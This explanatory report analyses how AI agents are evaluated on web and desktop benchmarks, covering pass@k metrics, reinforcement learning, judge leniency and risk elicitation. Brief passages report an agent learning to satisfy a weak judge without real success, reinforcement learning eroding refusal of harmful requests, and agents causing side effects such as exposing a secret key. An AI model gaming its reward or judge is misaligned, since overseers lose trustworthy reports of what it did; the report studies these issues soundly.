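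A developer could pause every attempt just before the purchase, then select only one to continue. This would prevent duplicate orders if each attempt had its own basket. But the item might sell out while the selector compares the attempts, and some tasks need an irreversible action halfway through, such as sending a message when the next step depends on the reply.

Extra attempts also add expense and delay. In the desktop tests with GPT-5, an attempt cost $0.72 and took 15 minutes on average. Nine additional attempts cost about $6.50 per task and raised success by 7.3 percentage points, or nearly $90 for each additional task completed, excluding the smaller costs of writing the accounts and selecting an attempt. Ten attempts in sequence would take two and a half hours. Running them in parallel is much faster, but many simultaneous visits to a live website may trigger the defences that block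 automated browsers.

### What would a closed gap prove about the model?

Single-attempt and any-attempt success can become equal or nearly equal for different reasons. An agent with a 50% chance of completing each task would have a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@5 of 97%.

| Change | Success the user sees | Success of each underlying attempt | pass@5 of the underlying agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 97% |
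| A scaffold that raises every task to 95% | 95% | 95% | almost 100% |
| A perfect selector with five attempts | 97% | 50% | 97% |
| A rule that makes the agent always repeat its usual choice | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Improvement from a better scaffold would be good evidence that the model had been unreliable rather than incapable, provided that the scaffold didn't supply the missing skill. Adding a time limit to commands or reporting a failed click gives the model no knowledge of the task, but an instruction such as "on KBB, set the year slider by typing in the box beside it" does. A developer can check whether the scaffold supplied the skill by testing it on websites that nobody considered when designing it.

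The selector would make the whole system dependable while leaving the model as inconsistent as before. It can also add ability of its own. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran Qwen3-VL-30B ten times on OSWorld, where it averaged 33.3%. Success rose to 40.9% when Qwen wrote the accounts of its attempts and chose among them, and to 51.5% when GPT-5 did both jobs. Qwen made all the attempts, so it had completed each of the successful tasks at least once, but more than half of the improvement to 51.5% depended on GPT-5's ability to recognise which attempts had succeeded.

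If the agent's usual choice is right on half of the tasks, the rule in the last row closes the gap without raising the success rate.

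## Does training turn occasional success into consistent success?

Training, unlike a new scaffold or selector, changes the model's weights, so it could make an agent succeed more often on tasks it already completes occasionally, or let it complete tasks it could not complete before. In browser-agent tests published so far, training has raised both single-attempt and any-attempt success, but the gap between them has stayed wide.

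### How an agent learns from its own attempts

Developers mainly use two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to predict the actions in recorded attempts by people or other models. In reinforcement learning, the agent makes its own attempts, a judge scores them, and software adjusts the weights to make the actions in successful attempts more likely. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained the first MolmoWeb with supervised fine-tuning and no reinforcement learning, according to The Decoder's *Ai2's fully open web agent MolmoWeb navigates the web using only screenshots*.

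*OpenWebRL*, published in June 2026 by researchers at the University of Illinois and Microsoft, uses both. The team first fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 412 successful attempts by a much larger Qwen model. The smaller model was then trained on about 2,200 tasks on live websites, with five attempts at each sampled task. GPT-4.1 judged each finished attempt from the instruction, the list of actions, the final answer and three recent screenshots. A success received a reward of 1 and a failure 0. An attempt that ended because the agent kept writing commands the browser software couldn't read received −1.

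The software compares each attempt with the other four at the same task. Its advantage, A, is

A = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If one attempt in five succeeds, the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the success has an advantage of 2 and each failure has an advantage of −0.5. If four succeed, each success has an advantage of 0.5 and the one failure has an advantage of −2. Rare successes and rare failures therefore have the strongest influence. Every token the model wrote during an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. A positive advantage makes the token more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, with a limit on how far one update can go.

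This is a crude way to assign credit. If the agent clicks on a blue blazer by mistake, switches to the black one and completes the task, training reinforces the wrong click along with the correction. Over thousands of attempts, wrong clicks should appear more often in failures than in successes, so training should make them rarer.

Learning from failures seems to help. *OpenWebRL* tested a version of its method that only imitated the agent's successful attempts. That version's success rate fell below 30% during training, while the full method's passed 50%. Both rates exclude tasks that technical faults cut short. The imitation version also lacked the full method's filter for uninformative tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning from failures.

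### Why mixed results are needed

When all five attempts succeed or all five fail, every reward equals the group's mean, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task. *OpenWebRL* discards such groups and keeps sampling until it has 48 groups with mixed results for each round of training. For a task with success rate p, the chance of mixed results in five attempts is 1 − p^5 − (1 − p)^5.

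| Success rate on the task | Chance that five attempts give mixed results |
|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 5% |
| 5% or 95% | 23% |
| 20% or 80% | 67% |
| 50% | 94% |

Averaged over a set of tasks, the chance that five attempts at a task include both a success and a failure equals pass@5 minus pass^5. The gap between occasional and consistent success therefore also measures how much an agent can learn from its own attempts. MolmoWeb-8B had mixed results on about 53% of Online-Mind2Web tasks, so it would get a usable training signal from roughly half the tasks of that difficulty.

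*OpenWebRL* needed about 54,000 attempts. If it kept 48 groups of five attempts in each of its 140 rounds, it used at most 33,600 of them to train the agent and left more than a third unused.

Mixed results are useful only if they reflect what the agent did. If a website blocks two of five attempts, training could penalise two reasonable plans, so the team drops attempts that fail for infrastructure reasons. A poor judge can also distort the results. When an untrained Qwen model with 8 billion parameters judged the attempts, the agent learned to satisfy the judge, so its rewards during training rose but its success rate on the benchmark suffered.

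An agent can't learn directly from a task it never completes, which is one reason to begin with demonstrations. Reinforcement learning raised success on the hard Online-Mind2Web tasks by only 2.3 points when the team started from the original Qwen model, compared with 22.3 points when they started from the fine-tuned model. The original model probably succeeded too rarely on long tasks to get much signal from them. However, a model fine-tuned on 1,900 attempts from a less carefully chosen set finished below the one fine-tuned on 412. The team suspects that heavier imitation left the model less able to change.

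### What should happen to the pass@k curve?

Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on 60% of a benchmark's tasks and never on the other 40%. Its pass@1 is 30%, and its pass@k approaches 60% as k grows. If training only makes existing successes more frequent, pass@1 can rise as far as 60%, but pass@k at large k stays near 60%. If training adds skill, the agent starts to complete some of the other 40%, and pass@k rises at every k. Training might also narrow the agent's behaviour so much that it stops completing some tasks it used to complete occasionally. Pass@k at large k would then fall even as pass@1 rose.

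The test requires a large k. In this example, making the existing successes completely reliable would also raise pass@4, from 56% to 60%, without enabling the agent to do any new tasks.

### Three versions of one agent

*OpenWebRL* reports single-attempt scores for the original model, the fine-tuned one and the final agent, each with a limit of 30 steps.

| Version | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop |
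|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 52.6% | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 60.2% | 47.0% | 48.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 74.1% | 67.0% | 64.0% |

GPT-4o judged attempts on WebVoyager and DeepShop, and o4-mini judged those on Online-Mind2Web. The o4-mini judge used instructions from an earlier project, AgentTrek, while MolmoWeb-8B was scored with WebJudge. The new agent's lead of almost 32 points over MolmoWeb-8B on Online-Mind2Web may therefore come partly from the difference in judging. The three rows of the table share the same judge on each benchmark, so they are easier to compare with one another.

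The team also measured pass@k for k from 1 to 4. On all three benchmarks, the final agent's curve is above those of the two earlier versions, and its pass@4 exceeds 90%. Sampling luck can't explain its lead over the original model on Online-Mind2Web. For a given average success rate, pass@4 is highest when every task has the same rate, so the original model, which averages 32.0%, can't have a pass@4 above 79%, at least 11 points below the final agent's.

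Its results are still far from consistent. On Online-Mind2Web, its pass@1 is 67.0% and its pass@4 is above 90%, a gap of at least 23 points, close to MolmoWeb-8B's 25. False passes may account for part of the gap.

The team concludes that the agent learned a richer range of workable strategies as well as more accurate actions, but its analysis of the agent's writing suggests a more modest change. Based on keyword searches, the agent summarised its earlier actions in 14.5% of steps at the start of reinforcement learning and 21.4% later on. It diagnosed obstacles, such as CAPTCHAs, in 14.2% of steps at the start and 23.7% later. Training made these existing habits more common. The analysis doesn't rule out new skills, because a keyword search can't detect something like a new way of using a date picker.

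Attempts also became shorter, from an average of 14.0 steps to 8.9. An agent that gets 97% of steps right would complete a 14-step task 65% of the time and a 9-step task 76% of the time, so a more direct route raises the success rate even if the agent gets no better at any single step. Some of the drop in steps may come from fewer attempts getting stuck.

### Did the agents become more consistent?

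Kar and colleagues provide a more detailed comparison, with up to eight attempts per task and models of three sizes. Two attempts per task are enough to calculate how often an agent repeats a success. If an agent completes a randomly chosen task, the probability that a second, independent attempt at the same task also succeeds is 2 − pass@2 / pass@1.

| Model size, on Online-Mind2Web | Single attempt | At least once in 8 | Chance of repeating a success |
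|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 13.3% → 24.1% | 38.2% → 55.6% | 49% → 59% |
| 4 billion | 23.2% → 35.2% | 46.9% → 64.1% | 65% → 69% |
| 8 billion | 28.6% → 39.2% | 54.4% → 68.8% | 69% → 72% |

After training, the two larger models succeeded much more often but were only slightly more likely to repeat a success. Training moved many tasks from almost never solved to sometimes solved, and these tasks held down the average consistency. The gap between the success rate on a single attempt and the rate of at least one success in eight attempts grew for all three models.

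The same thing happened on the other two live benchmarks, DeepShop and WebTailBench. Any-attempt success rose by more percentage points than single-attempt success for every model size on all three live benchmarks. The smallest model's pass@8 on DeepShop rose from 19.6% to 50.2%, while its pass@1 rose from 3.3% to 18.0%.

On new synthetic websites like those used in training, however, the 8-billion-parameter model's gap between single-attempt and eight-attempt success narrowed. Its success rate rose 13.7 points with one attempt and 10.7 points with eight. Practice on similar sites may make skills more dependable, but the eight-attempt rate also had less room to rise, because the untrained model already completed 77.9% of these tasks at least once in eight attempts.

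Kar and colleagues also checked whether the trained model had simply become better at finding buttons and other elements on a screen. On ScreenSpot-v2, a test of that ability, its score rose only from 93.95% to 94.50%. They conclude that the model had instead become better at navigating.

These curves compare the original models with models that had both supervised training and reinforcement learning, so they don't show the effect of reinforcement learning alone. The supervised stage used 51,700 successful attempts by a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and may have taught the smaller models methods they lacked. The choice of practice sites may also have helped, because Kar and colleagues analysed attempts at Online-Mind2Web's own tasks to decide which skills the synthetic websites should exercise. However, the model also improved on benchmarks they hadn't analysed this way.

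*OpAgent* (2026) compares a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version trained by reinforcement learning. On WebArena, the trained version led by 8.1 points with one attempt and by 10.7 points with five (pass@5). A higher pass@5 is better evidence of broader capability than of greater reliability, although *OpAgent* interprets the wider lead as a sign of more robust predictions.

### MolmoWeb 2

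Ai2 added reinforcement learning to the training of its next agent, MolmoWeb 2. It announced the agent on 2 December in three sizes, the largest with 27 billion parameters (Wiggers, 2026, *Introducing MolmoWeb 2*). The training followed the same outline as *OpenWebRL*, with supervised fine-tuning and then attempts on live websites, judged by another model. Because some attempts take much longer than others, Ai2 updated the model while some were still running, which cut the time per training step to about a third.

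Reinforcement learning raised the 27-billion-parameter model's success on Online-Mind2Web from 64.8% to 75.3%, according to Mynavi News' *Ai2、ブラウザ操作AI「MolmoWeb 2」公開 有害な依頼を断る判断を学習、拒否率95.5％* (2026). On Odysseys, a benchmark of longer browsing tasks, the share of tasks it completed in full rose from 37.8% to 46.0%. The 10.5-point rise on Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks is probably too large to be chance, since two runs of an agent as variable as MolmoWeb-8B would usually differ by less than 6 points.

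Reinforcement learning alone does not explain the rise from the first MolmoWeb's 35.3% to 75.3%, because the supervised version of MolmoWeb 2 had already reached 64.8%. The best-scoring model is also more than three times the size of the earlier one, and its training data include new examples of tasks that span several websites. The first MolmoWeb used Qwen3-8B as its language model, according to Ai2's *MolmoWeb 8B*, whereas Local Model Watch's *Ai2のMolmoWeb2-9B* (2026) lists the 9-billion-parameter version of the new agent under Qwen3.5. The judge apparently changed as well, from WebJudge with o4-mini to GPT-6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model named in Le Fil IA's *MolmoWeb 2* (2026), a machine-written summary of the announcement. Ai2 cautions that changes in websites and scoring methods can affect the results.

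The comparison before and after reinforcement learning is cleaner, but both scores are for single attempts. The 10.5-point gain could therefore come from greater reliability on tasks the agent could already sometimes do or from learning to do new ones. The same is true of the gain in *WebGym* (2026), where a simple form of reinforcement learning raised success on unseen tasks from 26.2% to 42.9%.

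Rewarding one kind of success can also make other behaviour less dependable. During supervised fine-tuning, Ai2 taught the MolmoWeb 2 models to refuse harmful requests, and then rewarded them for completing ordinary tasks. The largest model still refused 95.5% of harmful requests afterwards, but the 9-billion-parameter model's refusal rate fell from 93.7% to 88.9%.

### The dispute in mathematics and code

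Researchers have debated the same question in mathematics and programming, using far more attempts per problem. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the original models caught up and then solved more problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had made the models more efficient at finding solutions already within the original models' range, but had also narrowed that range. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, could extend it.

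One objection is that a model can reach the right answer to a mathematics problem through faulty reasoning, and hundreds of attempts give it many chances to do so. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted a solution only if its reasoning was also correct, and found that the trained model they examined stayed ahead of its base model even at large k. Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection by reading some of the original models' solutions to hard problems, and had found valid reasoning among them.

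Another reply is that the training was too short or too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of problems. The trained model solved some kinds of problem that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it made. The gains were largest where the original model was weakest. On some problems it already handled well, pass@k at large k hardly rose or even fell. Both sides may therefore be right about different tasks.

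The disagreement also depends on what counts as a new capability. Suppose a web task has five difficult steps, and an agent gets each one right 20% of the time. It will complete the task about once in 3,000 attempts. If practice on simpler tasks raises each step to 90%, it will complete the task 59% of the time. To a tester who made five attempts before the practice and five after, the task would almost certainly appear to go from impossible to routine. Yet the agent could already do every step occasionally, and training only made those steps reliable.

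### Why k = 4 is too small for browser agents

The table below uses the earlier hypothetical benchmark, where an agent succeeds half the time on 60% of the tasks, and shows two cases for its performance on the hard 40%.

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, 0% success on hard tasks | 30% | 56% | 60% |
| Before training, 1% success on hard tasks | 30% | 58% | 99% |
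| After training, 50% success on every task | 50% | 94% | 100% |

Pass@4 rises by more than 35 points from either starting point. Only the results at 400 attempts show whether the trained agent can do tasks that the original couldn't, or does the same tasks more often. *OpenWebRL*'s curves stop at four attempts, *OpAgent*'s at five and those of Kar and colleagues at eight. The crossovers that Yue and colleagues found usually appeared only after many more attempts. The browser results show that four to eight attempts by the original model don't make up for the lack of training, and that the trained agent's lead was still growing on live websites.

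A beta distribution fitted to the untrained 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's pass@1 and pass@2 suggests that the model would need roughly 50 attempts per task to match what Weblica-8B, the trained version, achieves in eight. A proper test would therefore need about 50 attempts per task. Judging that many attempts at every Online-Mind2Web task would cost about $150,000 for one model at Careerflow's prices.

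An automatic judge would be much cheaper, but if it wrongly passed 5% of failed attempts and its mistakes were independent, it would have a 92% chance of marking an impossible task as solved at least once in 50 attempts. The original model would then seem to catch up whether or not it had completed any more tasks. Lucky answers caused a similar problem in mathematics. For browser agents, the best solution is probably to use private copies of websites, where scripts can check the outcome. Researchers could then run the original, fine-tuned and reinforcement-trained versions of one model hundreds of times each, with the same scaffold. People could review the successes on tasks that a version completed only once or twice.

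## Can a benchmark score be read as a ceiling?

A benchmark score records how one model did with a particular scaffold, judge and set of rules at a particular time. Results since April 2025 show that it is not a limit on what that model can do, or on what AI agents in general can do, though readers often treat it as one.

### Online-Mind2Web scores from 2025 to 2026

In Xue and colleagues' human-judged results from April 2025, Operator scored highest, at 61.3%. Four other agents scored near 30%, and the best of them was SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024. Within a year, developers were reporting much higher scores. OpenAI announced 92.8% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and Steel.dev, which collects published scores, lists 97.0% for Browser Use's cloud service.

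| Agent | Judged by people | Judged by WebJudge | Other or unstated judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | – | – |
| SeeAct with GPT-4o | 30.7% | – | – |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | – | – |
| Operator | 61.3% | – | – |
| Claude 4.5 | 55.0% | 59.3% | – |
| Claude 4.0 | 61.0% | 47.7% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | 57.3% | – |
| Navigator | 78.7% | 64.7% | – |
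| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | – | – | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | – | – | 92.8% |
| Browser Use Cloud | – | – | 97.0% |

Dashes mark combinations that Steel.dev doesn't list.

The two highest scores are the hardest to interpret. In its announcement, OpenAI says that GPT-5.4 worked from screenshots alone, but doesn't specify the judge, number of attempts or retry rule. Steel.dev describes OpenAI's judge as screenshot-based and Browser Use's as a custom agent built with Anthropic's software, and warns against comparing the two scores directly. Its entry for Browser Use doesn't give a retry rule either. Retries could raise a score substantially. For example, an agent that completed 85% of tasks on the first attempt would score 92.5% if it completed half of the remaining tasks on retries.

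### Better models, better scaffolds or more lenient judges?

Xue and colleagues' own study provides the clearest evidence that better models raise scores. Human evaluators judged that Anthropic's computer-use agent completed 29.0% of tasks with Claude 3.5 and 56.3% with Claude 3.7. Success rose from 56.6% to 90.4% on easy tasks, from 20.3% to 49.0% on medium ones and from 14.9% to 32.4% on hard ones. Anthropic may have changed other parts of the agent too, but the new model is the obvious difference.

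Human verdicts also support some of the later progress. Yutori reported a human-judged score of 78.7% for its own product, Navigator. The company has an interest in the result, but the rise from about 30% to nearly 80% doesn't depend on an automatic judge.

Yutori's comparison also shows that automatic judging doesn't always raise scores. WebJudge gave three of the four agents scores 12 to 14 points lower than people did, and gave Claude 4.5 a score 4 points higher. The choice of judge also changed the ranking. Claude 4.5 trailed Claude 4.0 by 6 points when people judged, but led by almost 12 under WebJudge.

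Custom judges may be more lenient than WebJudge, and outsiders can't rejudge GPT-5.4's attempts because OpenAI hasn't published them. But a rough calculation limits how much of GPT-5.4's 92.8% score leniency could explain. If GPT-5.4 had completed 61.3% of tasks, as Operator did, the judge would have had to pass 81% of its failures to produce that score. The highest false-pass rate that Rosset and colleagues measured on this benchmark was 60%. Even at that rate, GPT-5.4's true success rate would be at least 82%. This estimate could be too high if a stronger agent's failures look more convincing than those of the small agent Rosset and colleagues studied, or if OpenAI allowed retries.

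The contribution of scaffolds is harder to isolate. Browser Use scored 30.0% with GPT-4o in Xue and colleagues' study and 97.0% with its cloud service, but the two results used different models, scaffolds and judges.

Some of the rise may also come from familiarity with the test. The tasks are public, so developers can tune an agent to the benchmark's 136 websites. OSU NLP asks developers not to train on the tasks and to start each task on the specified website, because a different site could make the task easier or harder. Readers of a self-reported score usually can't check whether a developer followed these rules.

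At 97%, an agent fails only nine of the 300 tasks, which leaves little room to measure further improvement. OpenAI has since used a Mind2Web benchmark to measure speed, and reported that GPT-6 Astra and updated software complete tasks 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol did. A score this high doesn't mean agents have mastered computer work. In June 2026, leading agents scored 79% to 83% on the original OSWorld, but the same agents completed at most about a fifth of the longer tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*.

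### Why OSWorld 2.0 scores seemed to triple

The 108 tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*, such as filing an expense claim from scattered receipts, take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. When the benchmark was released, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 20.6%. By August, developers reported scores of 62% to 73%, but most of the apparent increase came from a change of metric.

Tasks average about 27 checkpoints, and the 20.6% is the share of tasks on which Opus 4.8 met all of them. The benchmark also gives partial credit for checkpoints met, and the same run scored 54.8% on that measure. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 62.6% and Opus 4.8 at the same 54.8%, so it uses partial credit, although it doesn't name the metric. Anthropic described Claude Opus 5's 70.57% as a "first-attempt success rate", but this was also a partial-credit score. Anthropic's later report on Claude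 Fable 5.1 gives both measures and shows that Opus 5 fully completed only 39.6% of tasks.

| System | Who ran the test | All checkpoints met | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Benchmark's developers | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Simular's Sai | Simular | 28.3% | 73.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 41.7% | 77.9% |

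Sai, an agent from Simular, had the 73% score. According to Steel.dev, it completed 28.25% of tasks in full, about 8 points more than Opus 4.8 had in June. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, overstated this share by taking the score to mean that agents could handle about three-quarters of such tasks without human help.

An agent can earn high partial credit but complete few tasks, because missing a single checkpoint fails the whole task. If an agent met each of 27 checkpoints with an independent probability of 95%, it would complete the task only 25% of the time. The two measures can also rank agents differently. In Snorkel AI's test, Sai earned more partial credit than Opus 5 but completed fewer tasks.

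The tasks changed as well. The benchmark's developers released a revised version in August, and Anthropic retested Opus 5 on it with further fixes to the tasks and grading. The model's partial credit rose from 70.6% to 75.4%. Snorkel AI, a partner in the benchmark, now lists two full-completion rates for Opus 5 at maximum effort on its *OSWorld 2.0* page, 31.4% and 44.3%. Snorkel doesn't explain the difference there, but different versions of the tasks are a plausible cause.

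OpenAI and Google have also reported results on a subset of the revised tasks that doesn't need internet access. Google's 69.2% for Gemini 4 Argon is the best of three runs, according to Steel.dev. Choosing the best run inflates the score. If a model's overall score has a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, the best of three will typically be about 1.7 points above the model's average.

Anthropic's retests provide a cleaner comparison because all three models attempted the same tasks under the same conditions, five times each. Claude Fable 5 completed 36.1%, Opus 5 39.6% and Fable 5.1 41.7%. This is steady progress, but a much smaller gain than a rise from 20.6% to 73%.

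### The same model can score much higher

When newer models beat an old score, they show that it was not a ceiling for the technology, but to show that it was not a ceiling for the old model, you have to retest that same model with something else changed.

OpenAI first reported that GPT-5.3-Codex completed 64.7% of OSWorld-Verified, a test of shorter desktop tasks. In its GPT-5.4 announcement, it reported that the score rose to 74.0% when a new setting gave the model screenshots at their original resolution. Many of the earlier failures had apparently come from blurred images. Tools can have an even larger effect. In Anthropic's tests on reading specialised charts, Fable 5.1 scored 42.6% from the image alone and 86.2% when it could crop the image and run code.

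Step limits affect models differently. On *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 4.6% of tasks with a limit of 150 steps, 13.0% with 300 and 13.9% with 500. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% at all three limits. A tester who stopped at 150 steps would have concluded that GPT-5.5 was nearly three times as capable, although the two scored about the same with 500. Letting Opus 4.7 send several actions at once raised its score to 18.2%, though on 108 tasks a gain of 4 points could be due to chance.

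Safeguards can also lower a score. When Fable 5.1's safeguards interrupted an *OSWorld 2.0* task, Anthropic counted it as a failure. This scoring is reasonable for predicting what a customer will get, but readers can't tell from such a failure whether the model had the skill to finish.

A scaffold can add abilities as well as remove obstacles. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) gave its agent a command line on *OSWorld 2.0* in addition to the mouse and keyboard, whereas most official results relied on the screen alone. A higher score in that setup would show what the model can do with more tools, but not that it had become better at using a screen. GPT-5's score differed by 10 points between SeeAct and Browser-Use, so a result from one scaffold shouldn't be treated as a measure of the model itself.

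### Misreading pass@1, pass@any and old leaderboards

Pass@1 underestimates what a model can do, as MolmoWeb-8B's successes on later attempts showed. More attempts, a better scaffold or further training can raise pass@any, so it isn't a ceiling either. Pass@any shows what users will get only if something can pick out the successful attempt.

Old leaderboards usually make agents look weaker than they are. The highest score on the Princeton project's Online-Mind2Web page is 42.3%, and the project has stopped adding models. A reader who took that page as current in December 2026 would assume a top score about 50 points below the one OpenAI reported for GPT-5.4 in March. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) notes in September that the official leaderboard had not changed since 25 June, before the release of GPT-5.6 Sol. A pause can also leave other sites out of date. Epoch AI, for example,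 takes the results for its *OSWorld 2.0* chart from the public leaderboard. It does avoid the confusion over metrics by charting only full completion and storing partial credit separately.

### Which measure suits which decision?

| Decision | Most useful measure |
|---|---|
| Whether to try an agent once on a task the user can check | pass@1 |
| Whether to let an agent repeat a job unattended | pass^k, with k set to the number of repeats |
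| Whether to run several attempts and deliver one | Success after selection, with the selector that users will have |
| Whether a model could do something harmful | Any-attempt success with the strongest practical setup |

A high pass@1 leaves a lot of uncertainty about how reliably an agent can work unattended. If an agent's true pass@1 is 92.8%, its pass^10 could be anywhere from 47%, if every task has the same success rate, to 92.8%, if it always completes some tasks and never completes the others. An office that needs an agent to download the same report every working day should therefore measure how often the agent succeeds on that report. With a 95% success rate, the agent would have only a 36% chance of getting through 20 days without a failure. With a 99% success rate, the chance would be 82%.

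Even pass^k can miss harm that the success criteria don't cover. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, an agent can upload a project but expose a secret access key stored in one of the files. In another, an agent saw that the computer had about 398 MB of free space and still downloaded 372 MB of audio. *OSWorld 2.0* checks for such side effects separately from task completion, and anyone planning to leave an agent unattended needs both results.

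A customer quoted in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 announcement tested agents on about 30,000 property-tax and homeowners' association websites. GPT-5.4 succeeded 95% of the time on the first attempt and 100% of the time within three, so nearly all of its first failures were on tasks it could do. If software can recognise a failed lookup, the company can retry it, and would need an average of about 1.05 attempts per task if attempts are independent. However, the customer doesn't explain in the quotation how it identified successes, and the 100% would be misleading if the software sometimes accepted the wrong tax bill.

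A tester should therefore measure success after selection, using a number of attempts that the user can afford and the website will tolerate.

### Could a model do something harmful?

Someone trying to misuse a model can retry after a failure, change the scaffold and keep only the attempt that works. A low pass@1 is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe. Risk evaluators need to know whether any setup within an attacker's reach would succeed, so they try to draw out the model's best performance, a process called elicitation.

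Elicitation includes removing obstacles that an attacker might get around. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6's hacking skills with reduced safeguards so that refusals wouldn't be mistaken for inability. More time also raised the success rate on ExploitGym, which asks agents to turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 24.9% of tasks with a two-hour limit and 33.7% with a six-hour limit. Treating the two-hour score as a ceiling would have understated the six-hour score by more than a quarter.

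When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, apparently one without its usual restrictions. It also gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold for programming. This access makes a failure more informative, because an unrestricted version refuses less often, a well-configured scaffold causes fewer technical problems, and the reasoning can show whether the model misunderstood the task or made little effort.

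Even so, METR couldn't establish a precise limit. Its estimate of the length of software tasks the model could complete depended heavily on which results it counted. R&D World reports that one version of the analysis gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and that METR didn't consider any of its estimates a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. METR still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, so a risk judgement doesn't have to rest on one benchmark score.

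Ruling out rare successes takes many attempts. A tester would need about 600 failures in a row to rule out a success rate of 0.5% with 95% confidence, and the result would apply only to the setup tested.

Any-attempt success can also exaggerate the danger. If a bank locks an account after three failed logins, an attacker gets only three attempts at that account. Some attackers also won't be able to tell which attempt worked. Evaluators should set the number of attempts (k) to what an attacker could realistically make, and check apparent successes by hand.

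### What a score report should state

Most of the confusion in these examples would disappear if developers published a few more details with each score.

| Detail | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Metric and version of the tasks | Opus 4.8 scored 20.6% or 54.8% on the same run, depending on the metric |
| Attempts per task, with the number of successes on each task | Readers can calculate pass@k and pass^k for any k up to the number of attempts |
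| Model settings, scaffold and tools | A change in image resolution raised GPT-5.3-Codex's score by 9 points |
| Step or time limit | Opus 4.7's score tripled when the limit rose from 150 steps to 500 |
| Retry rules, and how many retries took place | Retries can turn a single-attempt score into an any-attempt score |
| Judge, with its false-pass and false-failure rates | The same attempts can get very different scores |
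| Test dates | Live websites and benchmark tasks change |
| Cost per task | A higher score may be too expensive to use |

Anthropic's account of Fable 5.1 on *OSWorld 2.0* covers much of this list. It gives both metrics, the version of the tasks, the number of runs, the step limit, the effort setting and the model that graded some answers. But it reports averages rather than results for each task. An average success rate of 41.7% over five attempts per task is, alone, compatible with a pass@5 from about 42% to 100% and a pass^5 from zero to about 42%. Anthropic has already completed the five runs, so publishing the number of successes for each task would take very little extra work.

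Publishing the attempts also helps, because others can then judge them again. Steel.dev notes that TinyFish and the maker of Agent Browser Protocol, both with Online-Mind2Web scores of about 90%, released results for all 300 tasks. For settings that developers can vary, a curve is more useful than a single number. In its safety report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI shows how performance changes with the amount of reasoning the model does.

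Cost should be reported per completed task as well as per attempt. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per *OSWorld 2.0* task and GPT-5.5 about $26, while Simular reports $15.70 for Sai. Dividing by the share of tasks each completed in full gives about $350, $196 and $56 per completed task. These figures exclude the cost of checking which tasks the agent completed.
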